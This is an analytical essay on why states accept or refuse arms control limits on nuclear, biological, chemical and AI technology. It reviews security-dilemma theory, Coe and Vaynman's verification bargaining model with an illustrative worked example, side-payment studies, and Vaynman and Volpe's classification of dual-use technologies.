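# Arms Control, Security and National Wealth: Why States Accept or Refuse Limits on Nuclear, Biological and AI Technology

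## How limits on weapons affect security and wealth

Arms control is an agreement between possible adversaries to limit the development, number, type or use of weapons, or of the technology behind them. A government considering such an agreement weighs its effects on security and on national wealth, meaning the state's accumulated assets and earning capacity, including any industry the limit would affect. Sometimes a limit can improve both. A country that agrees with its rival to build fewer missiles, for example, may end up safer and richer. The two goals can conflict when a technology also earns money in peacetime, as nuclear power, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) do.

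Arms control agreements are old but uncommon. In *Enemies in Agreement*, a book on when rivals sign them and how they design them, Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, the date of the earliest she could identify. They are only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Her count includes both bargains between evenly matched powers and terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

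### The aims of arms control

The most widely accepted definition of arms control comes from Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), one of the founding books of the field. It covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that serves to make war less likely, to reduce "its scope and violence if it occurs", or to lower "the political and economic costs of being prepared for it".

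These aims can conflict. Daase and Kuhn, in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, point out that a state may have to spend more on its forces to make war less likely, for example by buying communication systems that prevent false alarms or by moving troops back from a border. A hotline between two capitals lowers the risk of war but leaves the military balance and most of the military budget unchanged. Hotlines and similar voluntary steps, called confidence-building measures, reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Two states may even agree to increase some kinds of weapon if doing so makes a surprise attack less tempting.

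In practice, governments and scholars have put preventing war first. Larsen (2002), in *An Introduction to Arms Control*, writes that this aim came to overshadow the other two during the Cold War. The early theorists also expected controls to free resources for domestic use and promote general prosperity. But they considered only the money a limit would save, which made sense for the weapons they had in mind. They worried most about a surprise nuclear attack, and nuclear warheads have no civilian buyers, so a state that builds fewer of them loses no sales.

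Whether limits on weapons improve security is disputed, and the answer depends on why wars start. According to Jervis in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, arms control rests on the premise that hostile states almost always share some military interests, since both can lose from a war that neither wanted. Restraint on both sides makes each safer if wars grow out of mutual fear, but restraint may encourage an aggressive state if wars grow out of its ambitions. Jervis compares the outbreak of war in 1914, which many have blamed on threats and insecurity, with British conciliation a generation later, which also ended in war.

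Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, adds that some governments negotiate to gain an advantage. They seek terms that bind a rival more tightly than themselves, or that restrict the weapons at which the rival excels. A signature on a treaty is therefore poor evidence of motive, since the government may have wanted a saving for both sides or an advantage over the other. Maurer finds that successful agreements have usually served several purposes.

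### The security dilemma

No world police force protects states from attack, and no state can be sure what its neighbours intend, so each provides for its own defence. Many of the measures that make one state safer make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. For example, a state may enlarge its army because it feels exposed. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the new divisions are for defence or attack, so it enlarges its own army too. The first state now faces a stronger neighbour and recruits again. Both end up paying for an arms race that neither wanted, and a crisis between them becomes more dangerous.

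*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) cites a British army memorandum from 1903 in which W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the lines would cancel each other out, and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". Nicholson concluded that building was better on balance. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Each would then have been about as secure as if both had built, without spending the money.

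States use arms control agreements to try to reach that fourth outcome. According to Daase and Kuhn, an agreement can help by capping weapons, which restricts how far a race can go, and by having the sides exchange information, which makes each less uncertain about the other's forces and intentions.

### Dual use and verification

Dual-use technologies have both military and civilian applications. A railway, for example, carries troops and freight. Synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, is a current example that may yield materials for armies as well as biofuels and better medical treatments. Dual use makes a limit harder to draw. How much harder depends on how easily an outsider can tell the military uses from the civilian ones (distinguishability) and how deeply armed forces and businesses rely on the technology (integration).

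Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. A state can collect some of that evidence alone, with satellites, intercepted communications and spies. For the rest, it needs the other side to provide written declarations, permit overflights or admit inspectors. Good verification deters cheating and gives the other party time to respond if cheating happens anyway. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes the central technical difficulty as proving compliance without making espionage easier.

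### Three effects on wealth

A limit on a weapon can alter a state's wealth through the saved arming cost, the forgone civilian income and the exposed secrets.

The saved arming cost is the money and resources a state keeps because an agreement lets it build fewer weapons, and it gives a government a reason to accept limits. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) put world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5 per cent of world output, after eleven consecutive years of growth. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard such spending as a tremendous loss of wealth because rivals could in principle negotiate the same political outcomes without paying for the weapons. Any one agreement would save far less than the world total, since it covers only a few kinds of weapon and leaves most of the military budget alone. A state can also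 spend what it saves on weapons that the agreement does not cover.

Governments also differ in how much they value the money saved by limiting weapons. Jervis argues that the security dilemma weakens when pressing needs at home raise the opportunity cost of arms, because the gain from outarming a rival then looks smaller and a race looks more costly. Where arms manufacturers and the military strongly influence policy, some policymakers will see the same saving as a loss.

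Forgone civilian income is the income a state loses because a limit on a weapon also restricts peaceful uses of the same technology, and it makes a government more likely to refuse the limit. For example, a uranium enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so a state that gives up such plants loses a fuel business as well as a way to make bombs. The loss is smaller if negotiators can write a rule that restricts the weapon but allows the civilian trade. A country with a large industry would lose sales and jobs immediately, while a country without one would lose only the prospect of building it, though a poor country may value that prospect highly.

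Exposed secrets are military or commercial information that monitoring reveals beyond what shows compliance. Coe and Vaynman give the example of inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no prohibited weapons and also learn how best to attack it. They use the term "transparency–security trade-off" for the conflict between revealing enough to prove compliance and revealing so much that a rival gains a military advantage. Companies face a similar problem, since an inspector who visits a drug factory may learn how a competitor could copy its process.

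A government that fears exposure is more likely to refuse an agreement, or to accept one only with weak inspections, which leave it less certain that its rival complies. Vaynman recounts that when American officials were considering a possible treaty with the Soviet Union in 1988, Secretary of State George Shultz told his colleagues that they would have to balance the intrusiveness of the inspections they demanded against the effect on American security. Inspections also cost money, and Vaynman notes that frequent visits and extra satellites raise the bill, but she and Coe judge it usually negligible compared with the cost of arming or of war.

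A state's wealth affects its security, because wealth pays for future military strength. Suppose a state spends 2.5 per cent of its output on its forces, and accepting a limit would reduce its annual economic growth from 2.5 per cent to 2 per cent. After twenty years, its output would be (1.02/1.025)²⁰, or about 0.91, of what it would have been without the limit. If it still spent 2.5 per cent of output on its forces, its military budget would also be about 9 per cent smaller. To make up the difference, it would have to spend nearly 2.8 per cent.

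Even a government that cared only about security would have reason to resist a limit that slowed its economy, especially if its rival stayed outside the agreement or had less civilian income to lose. If both lost the same proportion of their income, the balance between them would stay roughly the same. Concern for the economy can also favour limits, because a state that cuts arms spending and puts the savings into roads, schools or research may be stronger in twenty years than one that bought weapons its rival then matched.

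### The timing claim

If the loss of civilian income is a main reason states refuse limits, a technology may be easier to restrict before an industry has grown around it. At that stage the income is still a forecast, since no company has built factories, no region depends on the jobs, and no ministry collects the taxes. Once the industry exists, a limit would hurt identifiable people who have money and votes and can lobby against it.

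There are reasons to doubt this hypothesis. When a technology is new, nobody knows quite what to prohibit. Daase and Kuhn observe that for technologies still in development, including AI, it is often unclear whether and how far their military potential can be realised. Governments may also refuse to give up an invention because each still hopes to profit most from it. And a mature industry has some interest in a clear rule that protects its ordinary trade and reputation.

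The claim would be supported if states had mostly accepted limits on new technologies but refused them on established ones, and if the officials who refused had cited commercial losses. Strict limits in fields that already had large industries would count against it. Chemical weapons are an obvious test, because the chemical industry had been large for generations before governments agreed to a comprehensive ban.

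### Treaties and evidence

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, forbids all members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from acquiring nuclear weapons. All members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for and inspects the civilian nuclear material of the members without nuclear weapons, under a system known as safeguards.

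The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile purposes. It has no inspectorate and no routine inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects military sites and commercial chemical plants.

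No comparable treaty limits the capabilities of AI systems. Daase and Kuhn suggest that such a treaty would be hard to write partly because emerging technologies are often intangible, and negotiators cannot restrict them the way they restrict missiles or tanks.

Different kinds of evidence on how states weigh security against wealth suit different questions. A bargaining model can show which conditions would allow an agreement to hold, provided that its assumptions are right. Coe and Vaynman, for instance, assume that inspections cost nothing to run, and their model includes no civilian income for a state to lose. Comparisons across many technologies can show whether a feature such as dual use tends to go with weaker treaties, but the cases are few and differ in many ways at once, so a pattern does not establish a cause. The negotiating record is the best source for the reasons officials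 gave one another, although it is lopsided (Maurer notes how few documents historians have from the Soviet side) and officials do not always give their real reasons. Economists can estimate what a restriction saves or costs only by comparing the world as it is with a guess about the world without the restriction. Engineers who study verification can establish that a method would detect a violation under stated conditions, but not whether any government would admit the equipment. How governments now act on AI is the most direct evidence about AI itself, but it covers only a few years, in which both the technology and the fears about it have changed quickly. A government's refusal today is therefore weak evidence of what it would do after a serious accident or a shift in the balance of power.

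## Bargaining models of when states accept limits

Wars are costly for both sides, yet they recur. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon called this the central puzzle about war. If two governments could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome beforehand and avoid the destruction. Arming raises the same puzzle, since rivals could in principle reach the same settlement without paying for the weapons.

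Coe and Vaynman argue that arming is harder to explain than war, because wars are rare and almost every state arms. They estimate in an online appendix that less than half of the world's 2016 military spending would have been enough to lift everyone above the World Bank's poverty line of $1.90 a day, supply bed nets wherever people lacked protection from malaria, find and treat everyone with HIV, and raise world spending on research and development by half.

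Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for why states refuse arms limits, fear that a rival will sign an agreement and then cheat, is incomplete. A government that means to comply could let its rival inspect, so a full explanation must also cover why states refuse inspections.

### Guns and butter

Economists describe the choice between military and civilian spending as guns versus butter. *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993) models this choice for two states with limited resources. In each of an endless series of periods, each state divides its resources between arms and the things it values for their own sake, and decides whether to attack the other. Powell identified conditions under which neither ever attacks, though each must still spend enough on arms to deter the other.

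In Powell's model, arms do not accumulate. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, likens this kind of arming to choosing how many soldiers to employ each year, and offers a model in which weapons do accumulate. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has a certain multiple of the defender's weapons, and each state can build one unit before the other reacts. Both keep building until one extra unit would no longer be enough to win. Each state stops at one unit if an attacker needs three times the defender's force, but at eleven, by Fearon's formula, if it needs only 1.1 times as much. When he lets the chance of victory vary more smoothly with the balance of arms, the states may instead fight at the outset, because building enough arms to reach stability would cost more than it was worth.

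Fearon also finds that states build more when they are worse at noticing a rival's sudden build-up. Better monitoring can therefore save money even without a treaty, because a state that can detect a build-up early needs a smaller force. His later model, in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), describes a feedback loop. When a state spends money on deterrence, peace becomes less valuable to it and war relatively more attractive, so its rival has to arm more to deter it.

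### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman add the possibility of a negotiated limit with monitoring. In their main model, only one state (the arming state) might arm, and the other (the monitoring state) tries to find out whether it is. The two states dispute issues, such as territory, worth a total of 1 in each period.

The monitoring state moves first. It can end the bargaining by taking a costly action, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or a build-up of its own. Otherwise it offers a division of the disputed issues for that period. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides in private whether to invest in new weapons.

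If an investment succeeds, the arming state reveals it immediately because showing its new strength gives it bargaining power, and from then on the monitoring state has to offer it more to avoid a conflict. A failed attempt may stay secret, but the monitoring state has some chance of detecting it, and a better chance if the arming state has opened itself to monitoring.

Without a deal, the arming state keeps out monitors and invests whenever it can. The monitoring state may tolerate this, or it may act early to stop the balance of power from shifting and to avoid the waste of a long build-up. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arming state keeps monitors out because openness would help its rival in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which both sides expect anyway. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that a state is hiding something forbidden.

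Under a deal, the arming state stops investing in weapons and in return receives a larger share of what the two states are bargaining over. If the monitoring state catches it cheating, both go back to behaving as they would without a deal. The reward comes from the resources that the two states save by not arming or fighting.

### Closed deals and the transparency requirement

In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, the arming state admits no monitors, and the other side relies on the evidence it can collect alone. Such a deal can hold if and only if

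δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where

- δ is the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one (below 1, because they prefer gains sooner);
- λ is the chance that an investment in arms succeeds within a period;
- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an investment that has not yet succeeded;
- k is the cost of investing for one period;
- S is the surplus from the deal, meaning the total value of the disputed issues over all periods minus what the two states would get if the deal collapsed;
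- W is what the arming state can expect from then on once it has the new weapons;
- V is what it can expect if its rival catches and punishes it.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, measured as the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left-hand side is the arming state's expected loss from cheating. The state would lose at most the whole surplus, and only if the cheating was discovered, either because the weapons programme succeeded and became public or because the monitoring state found it first.

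The deal therefore needs some minimum chance of detection, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The requirement is higher when a state is skilled in the technology and could arm quickly, or when a small violation would matter a great deal. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons, for example, needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs would shift the balance more if other states had none. Dual use makes the requirement harder to meet, since weapons that resemble civilian goods are harder to detect. Frequent false alarms also make it harder to meet, because a state that may be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply.

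### A worked example with civilian income

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Coe and Vaynman. Let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.15, W = 7 and V = 4. The disputed issues are worth 1 a period, so their total value over all periods is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the monitoring state would get 5.5 after a collapse, the surplus is 10 − 5.5 − 4 = 0.5.

The temptation to cheat is −0.15 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (7 − 4) = 0.12. The expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.5, where τ is the monitoring state's chance per period of catching a secret programme. A deal can hold if τ is at least about 0.19, where the expected loss equals the temptation. If the arming state were more skilled, with λ at 0.2 rather than 0.1, τ would need to be about 0.83.

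Now suppose that the limit also restricts peaceful uses of the technology and costs the two states a combined 0.03 a period in lost civilian income. This extension is not in Coe and Vaynman's paper, which leaves such restrictions to further research. The calculation assumes that the income returns in the period after the deal ends. Over all periods the loss is worth 0.03/(1 − 0.9) = 0.3, which reduces the surplus from 0.5 to 0.2. The chance of detection then has to reach about 0.63.

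| Civilian income lost per period | Surplus from the deal | Lowest chance of detection that supports a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.04 | 0.1 | No deal, even with certain detection |

When lost income reaches 0.04 a period, the deal fails even though both states would still be better off with it. The remaining surplus is 0.1, but even certain detection comes too late in the one case in ten where the weapons programme succeeds within the period. The arming state therefore expects to lose at most 0.09 by cheating, less than the 0.12 it expects to gain. If the periods were very short, the monitoring state could respond before much had happened, and near-certain detection would support a deal until lost income reached 0.05 a period and used up the entire surplus. Beyond that point no monitoring could help, because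 the limit would cost more than it saved.

The example suggests that a modest loss of civilian income can matter greatly for verification, but it cannot show how large such losses are for any real technology.

A broader ban is often easier to verify but more expensive. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a ban on making any mechanised vehicles, civilian or military, which the great powers could have agreed to between the world wars. Foreign observers would not have had to tell army vehicles from civilian ones, and no country could have mechanised its army quickly. But every country's civilian economy would have lost the value of the vehicles.

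In the worked example, suppose a ban on military vehicles alone would give the monitoring state a detection chance of 0.15, which is too low for a deal. If a ban on all vehicles raised that chance to 0.7, a deal could hold at a cost of 0.03 a period. At a cost of 0.035, the deal would fail because the required detection chance would rise to about 0.88.

### Open deals and the security requirement

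If satellites and spies are not good enough, the arming state can admit inspectors or share information, in what Coe and Vaynman call an open deal. The chance of detection then has to satisfy the same kind of inequality as before. But openness may also give the monitoring state a military advantage, so a second condition applies:

1 + δWₒ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here Wₒ is what the monitoring state could expect from a conflict fought while the arming state was open to monitoring, and V is what the arming state would get without a deal. The monitoring state could use what it had learned to attack or to build the right counter-weapons. The arming state could expel the inspectors and start arming. If these two options together are worth more than the deal, at least one side will walk away. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting limit on openness the security requirement.

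With the same illustrative numbers, the deal is safe only if the monitoring state's value from a conflict is no more than about 5.87. That value would be 5.5 without inspections, so inspections could raise it by about 7 per cent. If the limit also cost 0.03 a period in civilian income, the ceiling would fall to about 5.57, and inspections could raise the value by only 1 per cent. Forgone civilian income therefore makes a deal less able to survive the exposure of secrets, because it leaves less surplus to keep either side from walking away.

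An open deal is possible only if some level of access is intrusive enough to catch cheating and still safe for the arming state. Whether such a level exists depends on the severity of the transparency–security trade-off, which varies with the weapon and the state. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow to produce material. But a team could assemble bombs quickly at any of many military bases and pass off its tests as work on conventional explosives. Inspectors would therefore need far more access to enforce the ban on assembly, and would see far more that had nothing to do with it.

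The trade-off is also milder in a country where the press is free and civilian firms own the relevant plants than in one where the government is secretive and the army runs them. An inspector in the secretive country might learn about corruption, dissent among army officers or the true state of the economy.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complied. Each side would have to trust the monitor to report violations honestly and keep out the other side's spies. Better satellites and sensors could make inspections unnecessary for some weapons, and states with open societies should find it easier to reach agreements with one another.

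In most real arms races, both states arm. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case in their appendix and get similar results, except that the surplus must outweigh both states' temptation to cheat. In the worked example, if both states faced the same temptation and the surplus was still 0.5, each would need a detection chance of about 0.48 instead of 0.19. A civilian income loss of 0.03 per period would then rule out any closed deal.

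### When monitoring exposes nothing military

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two states will always make a deal if monitoring reveals nothing of military use, however tempting it is to cheat. If inspectors could detect any violation but learn nothing else, the monitoring state would know at once if the arming state broke the agreement, and could respond exactly as it would have done without one. Signing would leave the monitoring state no worse off militarily, and both states would save money while the agreement held.

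Coe and Vaynman find support for their theory in negotiations over warships, Cold War missiles and Iraq's weapons. All three concerned military programmes, where exposing secrets was an obvious worry, so these cases are a weaker test of the theory for a technology that also earns civilian income.

The prediction depends on a deal always leaving a surplus, which forgone civilian income can eliminate. Coe and Vaynman concede that inspections could prevent a deal if they cost enough, even if they exposed no secrets. Lost civilian income could prevent a deal in the same way, and for a valuable industry it could be much larger than an inspection budget. A government might then refuse a limit even if it could verify compliance perfectly and safely.

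The model also leaves out commercial secrets, since it counts exposed information only if it affects a conflict. If inspectors learn a trade secret and the inspected company loses sales to a firm in the monitoring state, that state gains part of what the inspected state loses. The surplus may survive, and the monitoring state could compensate the inspected one. If the sales go to firms in a third country, or companies respond by investing less in research, the surplus shrinks, as it does when a state forgoes civilian income.

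Coe and Vaynman also assume that the two states know each other's costs and prospects, and that only the existence of a surplus matters, not how the states divide it. Weisiger gives reasons to doubt that real negotiations work so smoothly. Each government wants the best terms and may hold out for political concessions. A government that seems eager for arms control invites its rival to demand more in return. According to Weisiger, American officials would not want to help Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for an agreement, while some Russian officials would rather keep arms control as a bargaining chip for talks about that war. Two states can therefore fail to agree even when a deal would benefit both.

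Some omissions instead lead to an underestimate of the surplus. One is the shared risk of disaster, which economists have studied in models that weigh growth against catastrophe. A limit that reduced this risk would add to the surplus.

### Paying a rival to accept a limit

A state that gains from an agreement can pay a state that loses. Kagan, Tishler and Weiss (2008), in a working paper for Israel's Samuel Neaman Institute, estimated what it would have cost to buy a limit on Syrian "terror weapons", their term for weapons of mass destruction that affect a relatively small area. The term excludes fully developed nuclear weapons. In their account, Syria could not afford to match Israel's conventional forces, so it turned to Scud missiles and to chemical and biological weapons, which were cheap to acquire and very expensive to defend against.

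In Kagan and colleagues' model, each government divides its budget between civilian services and two kinds of weapon. Its security depends on how its weapons compare with those its rival would use against them. The researchers first calculated what both governments would buy in 2003–2005 without an agreement. They then barred Syria from buying new terror weapons, let both governments adjust their budgets, and looked for the smallest payment that would leave Syria as well off as before.

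| Agreement over three years | Payment if the United States pays | Payment if Israel pays |
|---|---|---|
| No new terror weapons | $337 million | $330 million |
| No new weapons and a 7 per cent cut in the stock | $1,127 million | $907 million |
| No new weapons and a 20 per cent cut in the stock | $2,927 million | $2,472 million |

The freeze is cheap because Syria was buying few new terror weapons compared with what it already had. Even the largest Israeli payment is about 3 per cent of the three-year government budget that Kagan and colleagues used for Israel. Israel would be better off in each case. The price is slightly lower when Israel pays, because Israel then has less to spend on its own weapons, so Syria needs less compensation for its lost security.

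Under the freeze in which Israel pays Syria, Syria's spending on civilian services rises from $24.05 billion to $25.85 billion, and it also buys fewer conventional weapons. Israel gains mainly in security. Its civilian spending falls slightly because it pays Syria and moves money from missile defence and similar systems into conventional forces.

These figures are rough at best, because Kagan and colleagues had too little data for a proper statistical estimate and fitted two parameters for each country to eight data points. They assumed that Syria would keep its word and that neither government cared about ideology or past grievances, and they acknowledge that the true price would be higher if those things mattered. They also left out the possibility that a payment might encourage some other governments to acquire weapons in order to sell a promise to stop. Because the model includes no civilian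 income from the restricted technology, the price covers only Syria's loss of security.

### Technology as a payment

A government could also offer technology to its rival. Unlike money, know-how stays with the state that shares it. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2022), in *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion*, studied when military rivals would agree to such a transfer. In their model, a technological leader decides whether to offer its technology, and a laggard decides whether to accept it. Each then divides its resources between arms and consumer goods, knowing that the other could seize some of what it produces.

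If the leader shares dual-use technology with the laggard, both countries arm more. The laggard always gains, but the leader may lose if the laggard started far behind and much of each country's output is insecure, because the laggard then puts much of its new ability into weapons. The leader may therefore refuse to share under those conditions. Camacho and colleagues relate this to American restrictions on technology for China and Russia.

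When the technology is purely civilian, the laggard may be the one to refuse the transfer. It arms less after the transfer because its workers can earn more making consumer goods. But the leader arms more, because it has more to gain by seizing those goods. If the laggard started far behind and its output is only partly secure, the better technology can leave it worse off. In both cases, military rivalry can keep a poor country at a low level of technology.

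According to Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov, opening trade between two adversaries reduces their total arming, while opening trade with a friendly third country increases it. They found some suggestive support for this in data from around the end of the Cold War. A limit that cuts off civilian trade between rivals could therefore reduce both their income and the restraint on arming that trade had provided.

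### The limits of side payments

Side payments are most useful when a limit brings two states a combined gain but one of them bears most of the losses. If a ban shuts down one country's civilian industry and saves the other a large defence bill, the second can give the first part of what it saves. Payments can also discourage war. Camacho and colleagues cite models in which the poorer country has more to gain from fighting, and a transfer from the richer one reduces that gain. But Kagan and colleagues note that if the richer country is too poor to make the payment, a deal needs an outside sponsor.

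If a limit costs two rivals more than it saves them, a payment from one to the other cannot help, because it only moves money between them. An outside sponsor can add money. In the worked example, a loss of 0.04 a period ruled out any deal. If a sponsor paid 0.01 a period for as long as both sides complied, the net loss would fall to 0.03, and the deal could hold with a detection chance of about 0.63.

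Payments do not make cheating easier to detect. Paying everything in advance would remove the reward for continued compliance, so instalments are safer for the payer, but the recipient has to trust that they will continue. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite research on how peace can break down over the long run because a victory today would bring a lasting advantage, and in the extreme case would eliminate the rival and the need to arm. A government in that position would compare any offer with the prospect of never having to pay for an arms race again.

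## Comparisons across technologies and treaties

If the bargaining models are right, states should find it easier to limit weapons they can recognise from outside than weapons that look like civilian goods. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) checked this against the main technologies states have used to arm themselves in modern times. They point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian value, so dual use alone cannot explain why some limits fail. They looked instead at how dual-use technologies differ in distinguishability and integration.

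### How Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies

Scholars had no agreed list of military technologies, so Vaynman and Volpe built one. They started from existing lists, such as US government inventories of critical technologies, and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They kept a technology only if states had used it as a weapon or as a platform that carries weapons, which left 24 technologies.

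The rule excludes components, technologies that improve other weapons, support systems and means of production. Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix gives quick ratings for twelve excluded examples, including semiconductors, railways and high-performance computers. Ten of the twelve are hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No agreement limits them, so including them would have made the theory look more successful. Vaynman and Volpe left them out partly because states had little to gain from mutually limiting them.

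They rated distinguishability as high or low on four features:

- whether the military and civilian versions differ physically;
- whether developers make them in different ways;
- whether users deploy them differently;
- how long it takes to convert one into the other.

Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how cheap it is to adopt. It was rated separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy.

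Air defence illustrates how Vaynman and Volpe code technologies. They rate distinguishability as high because civilian radar has no missiles attached, is usually less sensitive, operates in the open and is slow to convert into an air defence system. They rate integration as high in both the military and civilian realms because air defence units sit beside almost every other kind of military force, and civilian radar serves airports, weather forecasters and farmers. Air defence is also expensive, which suggests low integration, but they give more weight to its many uses.

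The codebook sets no numerical thresholds, so this weighing is a matter of judgement. Coders must also note whether people at the time worried about telling military uses from civilian ones. If those people were the negotiators, the rating partly reflects the difficulty it is meant to explain.

Five technologies (biotechnology, drones, firearms, rockets and space technology) changed their ratings over time, so the 24 technologies produce 29 episodes.

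### Which technologies states agreed to limit

| Military uses | Integration | Episodes | Number with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Low | Long-range rockets from 1970; space technology to 1970 | 2 of 2 |
| Easy to distinguish | High | Air defence; aeroplanes; helicopters; airships; armoured vehicles; artillery; conventional explosives; cruise missiles; drones to 2006; firearms from 1840; lasers; machine guns; ships; railcars; submarines; torpedoes | 16 of 16 |
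| Hard to distinguish | Low | Biotechnology to 1953; chemical technology; firearms to 1840; hypersonic vehicles; rockets to 1970; nuclear technology | 3 of 6 |
| Hard to distinguish | High | Biotechnology from 1953; cyber weapons; drones from 2006; motor vehicles; space technology from 1970 | 1 of 5 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". A state can hide a violation inside ordinary civilian activity, so its rival needs intrusive inspections. But inspectors would also see equipment and methods that the state uses for many other purposes, so it refuses to admit them. When only one of these problems is present, negotiators can accept close inspection of an isolated technology, as they did with nuclear materials, or rely on satellites and spies to monitor a weapon that is easy to recognise.

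Biotechnology after 1953 is the only technology in the dead zone that states agreed to limit, through the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count it as moderate support for their theory because the convention has no means of verification. Outside the dead zone, states did not limit three technologies. Vaynman and Volpe think states failed to limit early rockets because violations were hard to detect, but had other reasons not to limit early firearms and hypersonic vehicles.

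The agreements also took the form the theory predicts in thirteen of the sixteen episodes with easily recognised, widely used weapons. For eight of these technologies, including ships and machine guns, states relied entirely on their own intelligence. Where they allowed inspectors, they restricted them. Under the Korean Armistice Agreement, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

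The data set uses "agreement" broadly, to include arrangements in which supplier states agree among themselves not to sell a technology to others. It also includes limits that victors imposed on defeated powers, as in the other three of the sixteen episodes (airships, railcars and torpedoes). Vaynman and Volpe treat these three as neutral evidence because a defeated country may have little choice but to accept intrusive inspections, which makes the effect of the technology hard to separate from the effect of the imbalance of power.

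### Rockets and satellites

The best evidence for the theory comes from technologies that changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known launch centres, while missiles sat in underground silos. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman had earlier given much of the credit to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that instead stressed the growing physical differences between space rockets and missiles.

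Space technology changed in the opposite direction. Early satellites did few things, and American officials thought they could recognise an orbiting weapon, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear and other strategic weapons in orbit without providing for inspection. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could approach and dock with other objects, which meant that a craft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage it. Armies came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses began to use them for shipping and surveying.

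Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The talks had already stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, although some scholars blame their failure on the collapse of US–Soviet relations after it. In June 1979, the same two governments had signed a treaty limiting missiles. Comparing the talks with that treaty is more persuasive than the totals in the table, because both involved the same rivals in nearly the same political climate.

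### How much the totals support each half of the theory

The totals strongly support the view that distinguishability matters. States reached agreements in all 18 episodes where military uses were easy to recognise, but in only 4 of the 11 where they were not. If the seven failures were distributed at random among the 29 episodes, the chance that all seven would be among those 11 is about 1 in 4,700. This calculation assumes that the episodes are independent, but they are not, because one treaty often covers several weapons.

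The evidence on integration is much weaker. States always agreed on easily recognised weapons, whatever the level of integration. In the 11 episodes involving weapons that were hard to recognise, states agreed in three of the six with low integration and one of the five with high integration. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the predicted direction about a third of the time.

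Even that gap depends on a doubtful classification. Chemical technology and biotechnology after 1953 both rate low on distinguishability, low on military integration and high on civilian integration. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the dead zone but chemical technology among the niche technologies because, they say, chemical weapons had a narrow military role. Yet they describe the military role of biological weapons as narrow too.

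If chemical technology were placed in the dead zone, two of the zone's six episodes would have agreements, and the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a serious counterexample because it has intrusive inspections. If biotechnology were moved out instead, the dead zone would contain no agreements, but the Biological Weapons Convention would contradict the prediction that states accept intrusive inspections of niche technologies.

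### Two effects of integration

Vaynman and Volpe argue that integration can discourage states from accepting limits on a technology, because inspections can expose more secrets as the technology spreads. Inspectors who check a civilian drone factory for armed drones, for example, may learn how the company builds its power systems.

Arms control can also cost a state civilian income. A treaty that restricted drones able to carry a weapon could reduce a drone factory's civilian sales even if no inspector ever visited. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states do not want to limit valuable civilian uses, and they criticise earlier explanations for ignoring this economic incentive. But they do not measure how much income each limit would have cost.

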